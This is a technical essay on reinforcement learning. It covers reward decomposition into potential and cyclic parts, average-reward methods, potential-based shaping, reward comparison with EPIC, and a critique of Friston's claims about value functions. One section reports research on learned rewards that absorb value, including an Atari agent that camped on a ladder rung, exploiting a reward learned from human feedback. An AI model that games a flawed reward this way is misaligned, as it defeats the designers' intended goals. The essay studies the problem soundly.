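If a discounted V exists for the circling policy, and the undiscounted equation only has a solution once we remove the gain, then the discounted V must hold the gain somewhere. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell in 1962:

V(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Here h is the centred bias. On our ring at γ = 0.9, the first term is 10 and the other two terms sum to (1.40, −0.66, −0.74). At γ = 0.99, the first term is 100 and the other two sum to (1.34, −0.67, −0.67). So the gain adds the same amount to V in every state, which doesn't indicate which way to move.

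Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a ring similar to ours. Their ring allows moves only in the A–B–C direction, and gives a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other two moves. Its gain is also 1, but its centred biases are 1, −1 and 0. Along these three moves, the two rewards differ by an undiscounted gradient, which changes the bias but not the gain, as potential shaping does.

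The common level slows down learning, because the agent has to learn it separately for each state. Naik and colleagues tested this on a row of seven states, where stepping off the right end gives a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gives a reward of 1, and both return the agent to the middle. Under a policy that moves left or right at random, the gain is 0.25, so the level is 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99. Subtracting a running average of the reward made TD learning reduce its error much faster, and the difference was larger at the higher γ. The final error was slightly higher than with ordinary TD learning, because the estimate of the average kept changing.

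### The best gain is the mean of a cycle

In a deterministic task with finitely many states, an agent that always takes the same action in the same state must eventually repeat a state and then follow a cycle forever. Its gain is the average reward on that cycle. Zhong and Ye (2026) use this fact in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Finding the best gain therefore means finding the cycle with the largest mean reward. Only simple cycles, which visit no state twice, need checking. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this by cutting a longer cycle into simple ones. The longer cycle's mean is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one simple cycle has a mean at least as high. The ring has five simple cycles. The three two-step cycles have mean 0, and the two laps have means of 1 and −1.

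Listing all the cycles is hopeless on a large graph, but Karp (1978) found a formula that avoids it. He stated it for the smallest mean, and reversing the signs gives the largest. Pick any starting state on a graph of n states where the agent can get from everywhere to everywhere. Let Hₖ(v) be the largest total reward on a walk of exactly k steps from the start to v. Then the best gain is

max over v of min over k < n of [Hₙ(v) − Hₖ(v)] / (n − k).

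These are the totals for the ring, starting from A. A dash means no walk of that length exists, and the formula skips that length.

| Steps | Ending at A | Ending at B | Ending at C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

For A, the two available ratios are (3 − 0)/3 = 1 and (3 − 0)/1 = 3, so the minimum is 1. The minimum is 0 for B and −3 for C. The largest of these three minimums is 1, which is the gain of the circling policy.

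Subtracting the best gain from every reward lowers both sides of the formula by the same amount, so we only need to prove it when the best cycle has a total of zero. No cycle then has a positive total, so cutting the loops out of a walk never lowers its reward. A walk of n steps must contain a loop, so some shorter walk to the same state has at least as much reward, and the minimum for each state is at most zero. Karp shows that this minimum is exactly zero for some state reached by going round the best cycle often enough. We compute each row of the table from the row above by checking every arrow once, so the total work grows as the number of states times the number of arrows.

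These walks also give a potential. After the subtraction, the largest totals over walks of any length from A to the three states of the ring are 0, 2 and 2, which is Φ again. On any such graph, the centred reward on an arrow can't exceed the difference between the totals at its two ends, since otherwise extending a walk along the arrow would give a larger total than the best walk. The two are equal on every arrow of the best cycle. The gain is thus the smallest constant we can subtract from every reward so that, for some potential, the difference along each arrow is at least the reward that remains.

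Howard's policy iteration, from 1960, is another way to find the best gain. It computes the gain and bias of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best under those numbers, and repeats. Zhong and Ye prove that on some deterministic tasks with at most four actions per state, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. If each round instead switches the action only in the state with the largest improvement, the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

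### Learning the gain and the bias from experience

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate g and h from the rewards it gets. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, do this with one error signal. In their Differential Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate ḡ of the best gain and a table of relative action values. After each move it computes

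δ = r − ḡ + max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a),

then adds a small multiple of δ to Q(s,a) and another small multiple to ḡ.

The ring shows why the error can correct the gain as well as the values. If the Q-values stay fixed for one lap in the A–B–C direction, and each move has the highest Q-value in its state, the Q-terms cancel and the errors sum to 3 − 3ḡ, whatever the Q-values are. The average error is therefore positive when ḡ is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, so the errors move ḡ toward 1.

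Wan and colleagues prove that the method converges if the task is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and if the step sizes and the frequency of updates to each state-action pair meet certain conditions. Without the communicating condition, the best gain could depend on where the agent starts. They tested the method on a queue of customers with different priorities waiting for ten servers. It performed well over a wide range of settings, typically reaching a reward of about 2.6 per step, where the best possible was close to 2.7. An older method, RVI Q-learning, estimates the gain from the values of chosen reference state-action pairs. Its performance varied a lot with that choice, and it did badly when the reference pair seldom came up.

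The original convergence proofs use step sizes that depend on how often the agent has visited the current state, which practitioners don't do. Blaser and colleagues prove that estimates of h converge with ordinary decreasing step sizes when the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. When the agent follows one policy and evaluates another, they give only sufficient conditions for convergence, and the general case is related to an old unsolved problem about the stability of matrices.

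*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) describes a further difficulty with deep networks, where two forms of the TD error, explicit and implicit, diverge. In the Atari game Breakout, the estimate of the average reward differed drastically depending on which error was used to update it. Using the explicit error made the estimate worse, which also made the learning target less stable, because the target contains that estimate.

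How much data an agent needs also depends on the bias. Zurek and Chen analyse a method that samples every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated task. For a discounted task, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. For an average-reward task, it grows in proportion to a bound on the optimal bias's span, the difference between its largest and smallest values. That span does not depend on the level that grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

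### Acting on V alone

Suppose an agent on the ring has the optimal values 11.40, 9.34 and 9.26 and a model of where each move leads, but no record of the rewards. It would naturally move to the neighbour with the higher value. From B it goes to A, and from A it goes back to B, since 9.34 is slightly more than 9.26. It then alternates between the two, gaining 3 and losing 3, for an average reward of zero. The values are correct, but they don't specify the reward for each move.

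An agent that also has the reward compares r + 0.9V(s') across actions. At B, the value is 1 + 8.34 = 9.34 for moving to C and −3 + 10.26 = 7.26 for moving to A, so the agent moves to C and keeps circling. An agent that stores Q already has these two numbers as its action values at B, so it doesn't need to look up the reward when it acts.

Action values hold more than V because there is one for each action in each state, six on the ring instead of three. In fact they determine the expected reward completely when the transition probabilities are known, since

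r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × the expected value of max Q(s',·).

For the move from B to A this gives 7.26 − 0.9 × 11.40 = −3. Q leaves out only how the reward of a single action varies with a random next state, and that variation doesn't affect expected returns. So the claim that reinforcement learning can represent only the gradient part is true of V alone, but false of an agent that combines V with the reward or learns action values.

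## Which part of the reward decides the best policy?

In a task that never ends, which policy is best depends only on the cyclic part of the reward, not on the part that a potential can represent. The ring of A, B and C shows this without discounting. Its reward in the A–B–C direction splits into a gradient part (2, 0, −2) and a cyclic part (1, 1, 1). An agent rewarded with only the gradient part averages zero per step in the long run, whatever it does. An agent rewarded with only the cyclic part does best by circling in the A–B–C direction, where it receives an average of 1 per step, just as it does with the full reward.

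### Why shaping cancels

The discounted gradient that potential shaping adds to a reward telescopes, as the first section showed, so the return G along a path of T steps becomes

G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't control Φ(s₀) because it doesn't choose where it starts. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

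*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves this one state at a time. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal Q-values gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task, so the optimal Q-values there are Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Under any policy, Q and V both shift by this same amount. Advantages are differences between Q and V, so they don't change, and a suboptimal policy is still worse than the best one by the same amount.

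The requirement that Φ be bounded matters only when there are infinitely many states. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a line of states on which the agent starts at 0 and can only move outwards, to the left or right. Suppose each step right gives a reward of 1 and each step left gives 0. This reward function has a potential because no two routes meet, but at γ = 0.9 going right has a return of 10 and going left has a return of 0. The potential on the right grows so fast that γᵀΦ(s_T) tends to 10 instead of 0.

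### When episodes end

Many tasks stop when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) then stays in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so the second is better. A designer adds a potential of 1,000 at the first, 10 at the second and 0 at the state before them. The reward is now 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

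This doesn't contradict the theorem. In the never-ending version of the task, the agent would wait in the first terminal state forever and receive (γ − 1) × 1,000 at each step. Discounted to the time of arrival, these rewards sum to −1,000, which cancels the bonus for getting there, but if the episode stops on arrival, the agent never receives them and keeps the bonus.

Grześ solves this by setting Φ to zero at whichever state an episode ends in, including a state where a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. An earlier proposal dropped the shaping reward on the last move only, but that leaves the same problem one step earlier, since the potentials of the states just before the end can differ too. Without discounting, Φ could have any value at the terminal states, as long as it is the same for all of them. With discounting, that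 value has to be zero, because otherwise the leftover term depends on how long the episode lasts.

Terminal states also explain an apparent exception to the rule. In Murphy's row of five cells, the agent gets 1 for entering one end and 0 for entering the other. Without discounting, this reward is a pure gradient, yet one end is better. We can represent the start of the next episode as an arrow from each end back to the middle, with a reward of 0. The loop through the rewarded end then sums to 1 and the loop through the other end sums to 0, so the reward has a cyclic part once episodes repeat.

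### A policy as a circulation

A second proof starts from how often an agent makes each move. The occupancy measure d(s,a,s') of a policy is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on the move from s to s' by action a. Over a long run, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, give or take one visit. The flow into each state therefore equals the flow out, which makes d a circulation. The gain is the sum of d(s,a,s') r(s,a,s') over all moves. For a gradient, we can group the terms by state:

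Σ d(s,a,s') [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] = Σ Φ(s) [flow into s − flow out of s] = 0.

A gradient therefore contributes nothing to the gain of any policy. On the ring, suppose the agent moves in the A–B–C direction with probability p in every state. It makes each of those three moves p/3 of the time and each reverse move (1 − p)/3 of the time, so its gain is

(p/3)(3 + 1 − 1) − ((1 − p)/3)(3 + 1 − 1) = 2p − 1.

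The rewards 3, 1 and −1 affect the gain only through their sum. Any other ring with a loop sum of 3 and rewards that change sign when the direction reverses would give the same gain. The weights used to split the reward don't matter either, because they only change which gradient is subtracted, and subtracting a gradient doesn't change the gain.

In the discounted case, a move made at time t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. Each visit to a state is either the start or the result of an arrival one step earlier, so the flow out of s equals μ(s) + γ × the flow into s, where μ(s) is the probability of starting there. Grouping by state as before gives

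Σ d(s,a,s') [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] = −Σ μ(s) Φ(s).

This is the average of −Φ(s₀) from the first proof, and it does not depend on the policy. Jenner and colleagues use the same regrouping to link the gradient to the divergence; here it is applied to an agent's flow.

Some of the cyclic part has no effect on the choice of policy. For example, a reward of −1 on every move of the ring is cyclic when there is no discounting, but it lowers every policy's gain by 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

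### Which additions are always safe

Potential shaping is safe in every task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows the converse, that no other addition to the reward is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the transitions. But designers usually know something about them. In a grid world, for instance, a designer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump across the map. Such knowledge rules out many tasks, so an addition that would do harm only in those tasks might be safe.

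Jenner and colleagues show that this kind of knowledge often gives the designer no extra freedom. They fix a graph of possible moves and call an addition F optimality-preserving if R and R + F have the same best policies for every reward R and every task whose moves all lie on the graph. They prove in Theorem 3 that the discounted gradient of a bounded potential always has this property, and that no other addition has it if the graph has distinguishing actions.

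A graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever the agent can move from a state s to two different states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. Suppose a state S has a single action, "go", which leads at random to X or Y, and X and Y each have one action, which leads back to S. A bonus of 5 for moving from S to X is not a gradient, because the total bonus is larger along a path that keeps visiting X than along one that keeps visiting Y. But the bonus can't change the best policy, because the agent never has a choice. Now suppose S has a second action that can lead to Y. The graph then allows a task in which "go" always leads to X and the new action always leads to Y. If the original reward slightly favours Y in that task, the bonus changes the best policy.

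The proof starts by setting R to zero. All policies are then equally good under R, so they must all be equally good under F. In particular, F must give the same reward for any two actions that lead from s to the same s', or the agent would prefer one of them. The proof then takes any two infinite paths from the same state and chooses a task in which the agent can follow either path with certainty. The two paths may use the same action in the same state to reach different states, so the proof distinguishes the actions by relabelling one of them, which doesn't change the reward F gives. Both paths are optimal, so they have equal returns, which is the test for a discounted potential from the first section.

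Many more changes to the reward are safe when the designer knows both the transition probabilities and the original reward. On the ring, for example, increasing the reward for moving from A to B by 1, to 4, adds a cyclic part, but circling is still best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether potentials are still the only safe additions under conditions weaker than distinguishing actions.

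### What shaping does change

Shaping with a potential does not change the best policy, but it can greatly change how long an agent takes to find it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* tested this on a grid with a reward of −1 per step, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was a rough estimate of the optimal value, minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, and it substantially reduced learning time.

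The ideal potential would be the optimal value function V*. Every state in the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero, and each action's expected shaped reward is its advantage, so the agent only has to find an action whose shaped reward averages zero.

Even this potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used it on a 25 by 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, varying only the initial Q-values. Agents that started with every Q-value at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. If the initial values are too high, every untried action looks better than the best one, so the agent has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action the agent tries looks good even if it is poor. Starting at 0 led to fast convergence, though performance took longer to settle.

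Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. A fixed potential is thus a first guess at the values, which is why the starting point matters so much. Müller and Kudenko use this to correct a poor starting point by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts all the rewards between those states equally. But the potential has to stay at zero in terminal states, so the shift can make ending the episode look much too attractive or much too unattractive early in training.

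Current systems often change the shaping signal while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares twelve families of such methods and points out that the classical guarantee covers potentials that don't change over time. It is still an open question how fast a shaping signal can adapt before it destabilises the learner.

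### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same best policies, so optimal behaviour alone is never enough to distinguish them. Someone who watches an agent circle the ring can infer that laps in that direction give positive total reward, but not whether the agent prefers being at A to being at B.

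Watching the agent in new surroundings doesn't remove this ambiguity, because shaping doesn't change the best policy under any transition probabilities. Changing the discount factor can remove it. Suppose a reward includes a shaping term with a potential of 10 at B and 0 elsewhere, designed for γ = 0.9. The term adds 9 for entering B and −10 for leaving it on the next step, which cancel at γ = 0.9. For an agent with γ = 0.5, they are worth 9 − 5 = 4 in total, which gives it an extra reason to visit B. Assuming that the reward has the form r(s,a) can also help, because the averaged shaping term then changes with the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues relate ambiguities of this kind to the intended use of the inferred reward. An unknown potential does no harm if the reward is used only to compute a best policy for a task with the same discount factor.

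It does cause trouble for anyone who wants to check a learned reward against a known one, since two equivalent rewards can have very different numbers on every move. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, address this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward into a standard form that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping. For rewards that don't depend on the action, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) writes this form as

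C(s,s') = R(s,s') + E[γR(s',S') − R(s,S') − γR(S,S')],

where S and S' are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If a potential raises Φ(s), it lowers R(s,s') and raises −R(s,S') by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. On the ring with γ = 1, equal probabilities for the three states and a reward of 0 for waiting, C is 1 on each move in the A–B–C direction and −1 on each reverse move. This is the cyclic part again.

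EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Because S and S' are independent, the formula also needs rewards for moves that may be impossible. Suppose two models assign the same rewards to all six moves of the ring, but one assigns 3 to waiting at A and the other assigns 0. The ring doesn't allow waiting, so the models differ only on an impossible move. Even if we compare their standard forms only on the six real moves, the correlation is 0.77 and the EPIC distance is 0.34. The divergence-free form from the second section gives them a distance of zero. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) identifies a related weakness, which is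 that EPIC evaluates learned rewards even on moves unlike those in their training data, where they can be inaccurate.

### When a learned reward absorbs value

A potential is harmless only if the agent is rewarded for changes in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the level of V instead. It distinguishes terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which lead to something else the person wants. The reward should express the terminal goals, but the value function also gives credit to the instrumental ones because it includes the rewards they lead to.

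The example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and a large amount M in the terminal-goal state. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full round takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19. If the value of the common state is set to 0, the relative values are 16.76 for the instrumental state and 18.88 for the terminal goal.

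| Policy | Gain under the true reward | Gain if the agent is paid V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep going round | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| Stay at the instrumental state | −1 | 16.76 |

An agent whose reward is V stays at the instrumental state forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. If its reward were instead the true reward plus the change in V on each move, staying would add V(s) − V(s) = 0, and going round the cycle would still be best.

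With these numbers, a mixture of about 13% V and 87% true reward is enough to make the agent stay. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, about 0.2% V is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of V leads to the worst policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A reward learned from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour can end up containing V. A common learning method assumes that people prefer the stretch with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where each stretch ends. Under that assumption, when someone compares two moves from the same state, the log-odds of the choice are the difference in V between the two states reached. The method fits that difference as a difference in reward, so with enough comparisons linking all the states, the reward it learns is V plus a constant. With longer stretches,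 it learns a mixture of reward and value.

It is less certain how often this happens in practice. The proofs cover one small example and assume a particular model of human choice, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real tasks. They point to a case from 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, and the reward learned from human feedback was high when it climbed. The trained agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level.

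The outcome differs if people's choices reflect advantages instead of values. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who note that using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies. This follows from the shaping theorem, because the optimal advantage is the expected reward after shaping with V*. But the guarantee requires the exact advantage, and Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

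## Can a value function specify behaviour that never settles?

An agent on the ring that acts on V alone steps back and forth between two states instead of circling. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) argue much more broadly, about continuous motion, that value functions can only specify behaviour that comes to rest, so they can't account for animals that wander, circle or repeat a routine. In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) say that no value function of states can specify movements with rotational components, such as walking, reading and writing.

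Both papers are part of the research on the free energy principle, the idea that living things persist by keeping their sensory input unsurprising under their own model of the world. Readers can accept or reject the claim about value without taking a view on that principle.

### Splitting a flow

In continuous motion, the state x is a point in space, and a policy gives a velocity f(x) at each point, forming a flow. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. The divergence of a flow is the rate at which it spreads out from a point, and its curl measures rotation. In the plane, the curl is the loop sum around a tiny loop divided by the area inside. A gradient has zero curl because its loop sums are zero.

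The Helmholtz decomposition writes a flow as

f = ∇φ + s,

where φ is a scalar and s has zero divergence. It is the continuous counterpart of the split on a graph. *HDNet* (2024), a paper on estimating flows from images, describes the usual calculation. Taking the divergence of both sides removes s and leaves ∇²φ = ∇·f, which is Poisson's equation. One solves it for φ, then subtracts ∇φ from f to get s.

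On a bounded region, the split into a gradient part and a divergence-free part s is not unique (*A Variational Surface-Evolution Perspective for Optimal Transport between Densities*, 2021). For example, a steady wind across a disc, with velocity (1, 0) everywhere, could go into either part, because it is the gradient of the first coordinate and also has zero divergence. Requiring that s never crosses the edge of the disc makes the split unique and puts the whole wind in the gradient part.

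### Value as time spent

Friston and Ao use a version of this split for noisy motion. Suppose that an agent follows the flow f while random disturbances push it about, and that in the long run it spends a stable share of its time near each point. Let p(x) be the density of that time. Friston and Ao define value as V(x) = ln p(x), so a state has high value if the agent is often there. They then write the flow as

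f = Γ∇V + Q∇V.

Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. The first term moves the agent towards higher V, which counteracts the scattering effect of the noise. The second is at right angles to ∇V and moves the agent along contours of equal probability. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) compares this second term to stirring, which keeps a fluid moving without changing how it is distributed.

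An example in the plane shows what V leaves out. Let J be a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that Jx is at right angles to x, and take

f(x) = −x + qJx

with noise of strength Γ = 1. The agent heads for the centre and circles it at a rate set by q. Its density is a round bell curve, and V(x) = −½|x|² plus a constant, for every value of q. An agent that circles quickly to the left, one that circles quickly to the right and one that doesn't circle at all have exactly the same V. So if value means log density, Friston and Ao are right that it does not specify the policy.

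### Two meanings of value

In reinforcement learning, V is the expected sum of future rewards, which need not be related to how often the agent visits a state. The agent that always circles the ring spends a third of its time in each of the three states, so its log density is the same in all three, but its discounted values differ.

Friston and Ao connect the two meanings by working backwards. Given a flow and its log density V, they define the cost of a state as the expected rate at which V rises there, which without noise is

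c(x) = f(x)·∇V(x).

V is then the negative of the total future cost by construction. One example is the Lorenz attractor, a three-variable system whose path loops around two lobes without ever repeating. The space was divided into 96 bins along each axis, the density was computed, and V and the cost were calculated from it.

Friston and Ao conclude from this that one can derive a cost from any flow but can't specify any flow with a cost. The equation above does leave the flow open, because at each point it determines only the component of f along ∇V, and a flow in three dimensions has two more components. But that equation evaluates a policy that has already been chosen. An optimal controller also has to choose, and under Friston and Ao's own equation for that choice, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, it takes the action u that maximises f(x,u)·∇V. If the available flows contain rotation,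 the chosen flow can contain it too.

One can conclude that optimal control leads only to fixed points only by assuming that the chosen flow is Γ∇V, with no circulating term. Friston and Ao recognise that this is restrictive. They say that the value of each state is enough to specify a policy only if the environment permits policies without circulation. Yet they also say that optimal control schemes in general are limited to describing "agents who would optimally do nothing". Whether that is true depends on the reward and the dynamics.

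### When the reward depends only on position

Suppose an agent at position x can choose any velocity u. It receives reward at the rate r(x) − ½|u|², where the second term penalises fast movement. Reward received t units of time from now is weighted by e^(−ρt), so the discount factor per unit of time is e^(−ρ).

Over a short time dt, the agent collects (r − ½|u|²)dt and its position moves by u dt, which changes V by u·∇V dt. Discounting lowers the value of what follows by ρV dt. Setting V equal to the best available total and cancelling gives

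ρV = max over u of [r(x) − ½|u|² + u·∇V].

The terms with u are equal to ½|∇V|² − ½|u − ∇V|², so the best action is

u = ∇V.

This flow has no rotation, and wherever the agent moves, V rises along its path at the rate |∇V|². The agent can't return to a point it has left, because V would have to be higher there than before. When V is bounded, the integral of |u|² over all time can't exceed the difference between V's highest and lowest values, so the agent must eventually slow down.

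Friston and Ao's conclusion therefore holds for tasks of this kind, because an agent going round a loop could stop at the point on it where r is highest, collect at least as much reward from r, and avoid the penalty for moving.

### When the reward depends on direction

Now add a reward ω(x)·u, where ω is an arrow at each point and the agent gains by moving along it. Over a time dt this pays ω·dx, which depends on the path and not on the speed. It is the continuous form of a transition reward. The terms with u are now (ω + ∇V)·u − ½|u|², so the best action is

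u = ω + ∇V.

Since ∇V has no curl, the curl of the agent's flow equals the curl of the reward ω. V can still change the agent's path.

To get an agent that circles for ever, take ω(x) = Jx, which pays for moving anticlockwise, and r(x) = −½k(|x| − 1)², which penalises leaving the unit circle. By symmetry, V depends only on the distance from the centre, and the equation becomes

ρV = −½k(|x| − 1)² + ½|x|² + ½(V')²,

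where V' is the slope of V in the outward direction. For k above 1, its solution is a parabola in |x| that peaks at |x| = k/(k − 1). The peak is slightly outside the unit circle because ω pays more further out. With k = 101 it is at 1.01.

The slope of V brings the agent to this radius from either side. Once there, ∇V = 0 and u = Jx, so the agent goes round once every 2π units of time, at a constant speed of 1.01. On each lap it receives 6.41 for the direction of travel and loses 3.20 for speed and 0.03 for being off the unit circle. The net reward is about 3.17 per lap, or 0.505 per unit of time, compared with 0 for standing still on the unit circle. V is constant at this radius, so an agent that only climbed V would stop when it got there.

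If ω is the gradient of some function ψ, V can cancel it. Without discounting, adding the reward ∇ψ·u changes the agent's relative values from V₀ to V₀ − ψ. Its best action is then ∇ψ + ∇(V₀ − ψ) = ∇V₀, the same as without the extra reward. With discounting, the cancellation is exact if the extra reward is ∇ψ·u − ρψ, which is the continuous form of potential shaping.

If the space has a hole, zero curl does not guarantee that V can cancel ω, just as on a graph with a hole. Suppose a wall keeps the agent away from the centre, and let ω(x) = Jx/|x|². This has zero curl everywhere the agent can go, but one anticlockwise lap around the wall gives a total reward of 2π at any radius, so ω is not the gradient of any ψ. Friston and colleagues state that a value function can specify only the curl-free part of a trajectory. This needs the further condition that the space has no holes.

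### When the world supplies the rotation

An agent can circle forever without being rewarded for moving in a particular direction. Suppose the agent is in a whirlpool, so that its velocity is Jx + u, and the reward is again r(x) − ½|u|² with the same penalty for leaving the unit circle. The best action is u = ∇V, a pure gradient. V peaks on the unit circle, so once the agent reaches it, the optimal action is u = 0 and the whirlpool carries the agent around forever.

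The same thing can happen in a discrete task with rewards only on states, which is how Friston and colleagues define a Markov decision process. Take three states, Eating, Sated and Hungry, with a reward of 1 for being in Eating and 0 for the other two. Eating always leads to Sated. From Sated the agent can stay or move to Hungry, and from Hungry it can stay or move to Eating. The best policy is to keep going round. At γ = 0.9, the values are

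| State | Reward | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating | 1 | 3.69 |
| Sated | 0 | 2.99 |
| Hungry | 0 | 3.32 |

An agent that knows only these values and the possible moves will also keep cycling. It chooses to move from Sated to Hungry and from Hungry to Eating, and is then forced from Eating back to Sated. In this task, V and a model of the moves therefore specify behaviour that never settles. The freely moving agent did not cycle because it could stop at the best point of the loop, which this agent cannot do.

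A defender of Friston and Ao can correctly reply that the rotation in each of these cases comes from ω, the whirlpool, or the rule that Eating leads to Sated, and not from value, as one would expect from their decomposition. This supports the claim that V doesn't fully specify a policy, but not the claim that optimal control can't produce wandering or circling, because an optimal controller also uses the reward and the dynamics.

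Any smooth flow f is optimal for some reward, if the reward may depend on the motion u. Let the reward rate be −½|u − f(x)|². The most an agent can get is zero, which it gets by following f exactly, so V is zero everywhere. This covers the Lorenz attractor, which Friston and Ao give as a policy that no cost function can specify. One may object that such a reward merely restates the policy. That is a serious objection for anyone who wants to explain where behaviour comes from, but a reward that restates the policy still represents its rotation.

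### Specifying the flow directly

Friston and Ao propose starting from the flow instead of the value function. Their agent has prior beliefs about how its state will move, and it acts to make its sensations match those beliefs. They call this active inference.

They demonstrate it on the mountain car problem. A car has to park partway up a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight there from the valley, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent expects to move like a ball rolling on the landscape, with an acceleration of

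c(x) × velocity − slope of the landscape.

The divergence of this flow equals c(x), which Friston and Ao use as the cost. Away from the parking place, c is about 1, so the car expects to speed up, as if friction were negative. At the parking place, c is −31, so the car expects very strong friction. The real friction is a constant 1/8, and the car uses its engine to make up the difference between its expected and actual motion. It swings back and forth until it reaches the parking place, where it stops.

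The car does this without learning a value function and without repeated trials, although it already knows the shape of the landscape. In a second simulation, Friston and Ao add a variable for satiety, which rises when the cost is low and then fades. The car now visits the parking place, returns to the valley to rest, and sets out again when its satiety has worn off.

These simulations show that one can specify restless behaviour without a value function, but not that a value function would fail at the same task. Satiety is part of the car's state, as in the three-state example, and a controller that maximises reward can also include satiety in its state. Friston and Ao acknowledge that their scheme is less efficient at minimising total cost.

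The two approaches are closer than they seem from the argument. If an agent expects the velocity f(x), with Gaussian errors of unit variance, then the log-probability of moving at velocity u is −½|u − f(x)|² plus a constant. Suppressing surprising deviations from the expected flow is then the same as maximising the reward that made f optimal above. Friston and colleagues say that prior beliefs can reproduce any optimal policy, and that some prior beliefs have no equivalent in terms of value. The second claim is true when reward depends only on position and the agent moves freely, but false when reward can depend on motion.

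### Later statements and disputes

Later work keeps the decomposition and develops the circulating part. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, suggest that circulation may be ubiquitous in animals with brains, in the pacemakers and pattern generators behind breathing and vocal sounds. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), work on the free energy principle has identified the part of the flow that follows contours of equal probability as the exploratory part. *Bayesian mechanics of self-organising systems* (2023) notes that earlier work chose Q independently of the potential, and proposes deriving both parts of the flow from a single function. *Embodied skillful performance*, which concerns movement, cites Friston among those who criticise optimal control for relying on cost functions and the value of states.

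The best-known technical dispute is over the claim that the inside of a system appears to infer what lies outside if a suitable boundary separates the two. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) proves by counterexample that a central lemma in the original argument for this claim is wrong when taken at face value. Friston and colleagues reply that some of the critique's observations are correct but that none undermines the principle, and they state which conditions on the flow are sufficient for such a boundary. The claim about value functions needs neither the boundary nor the inference, so it doesn't depend on that lemma.

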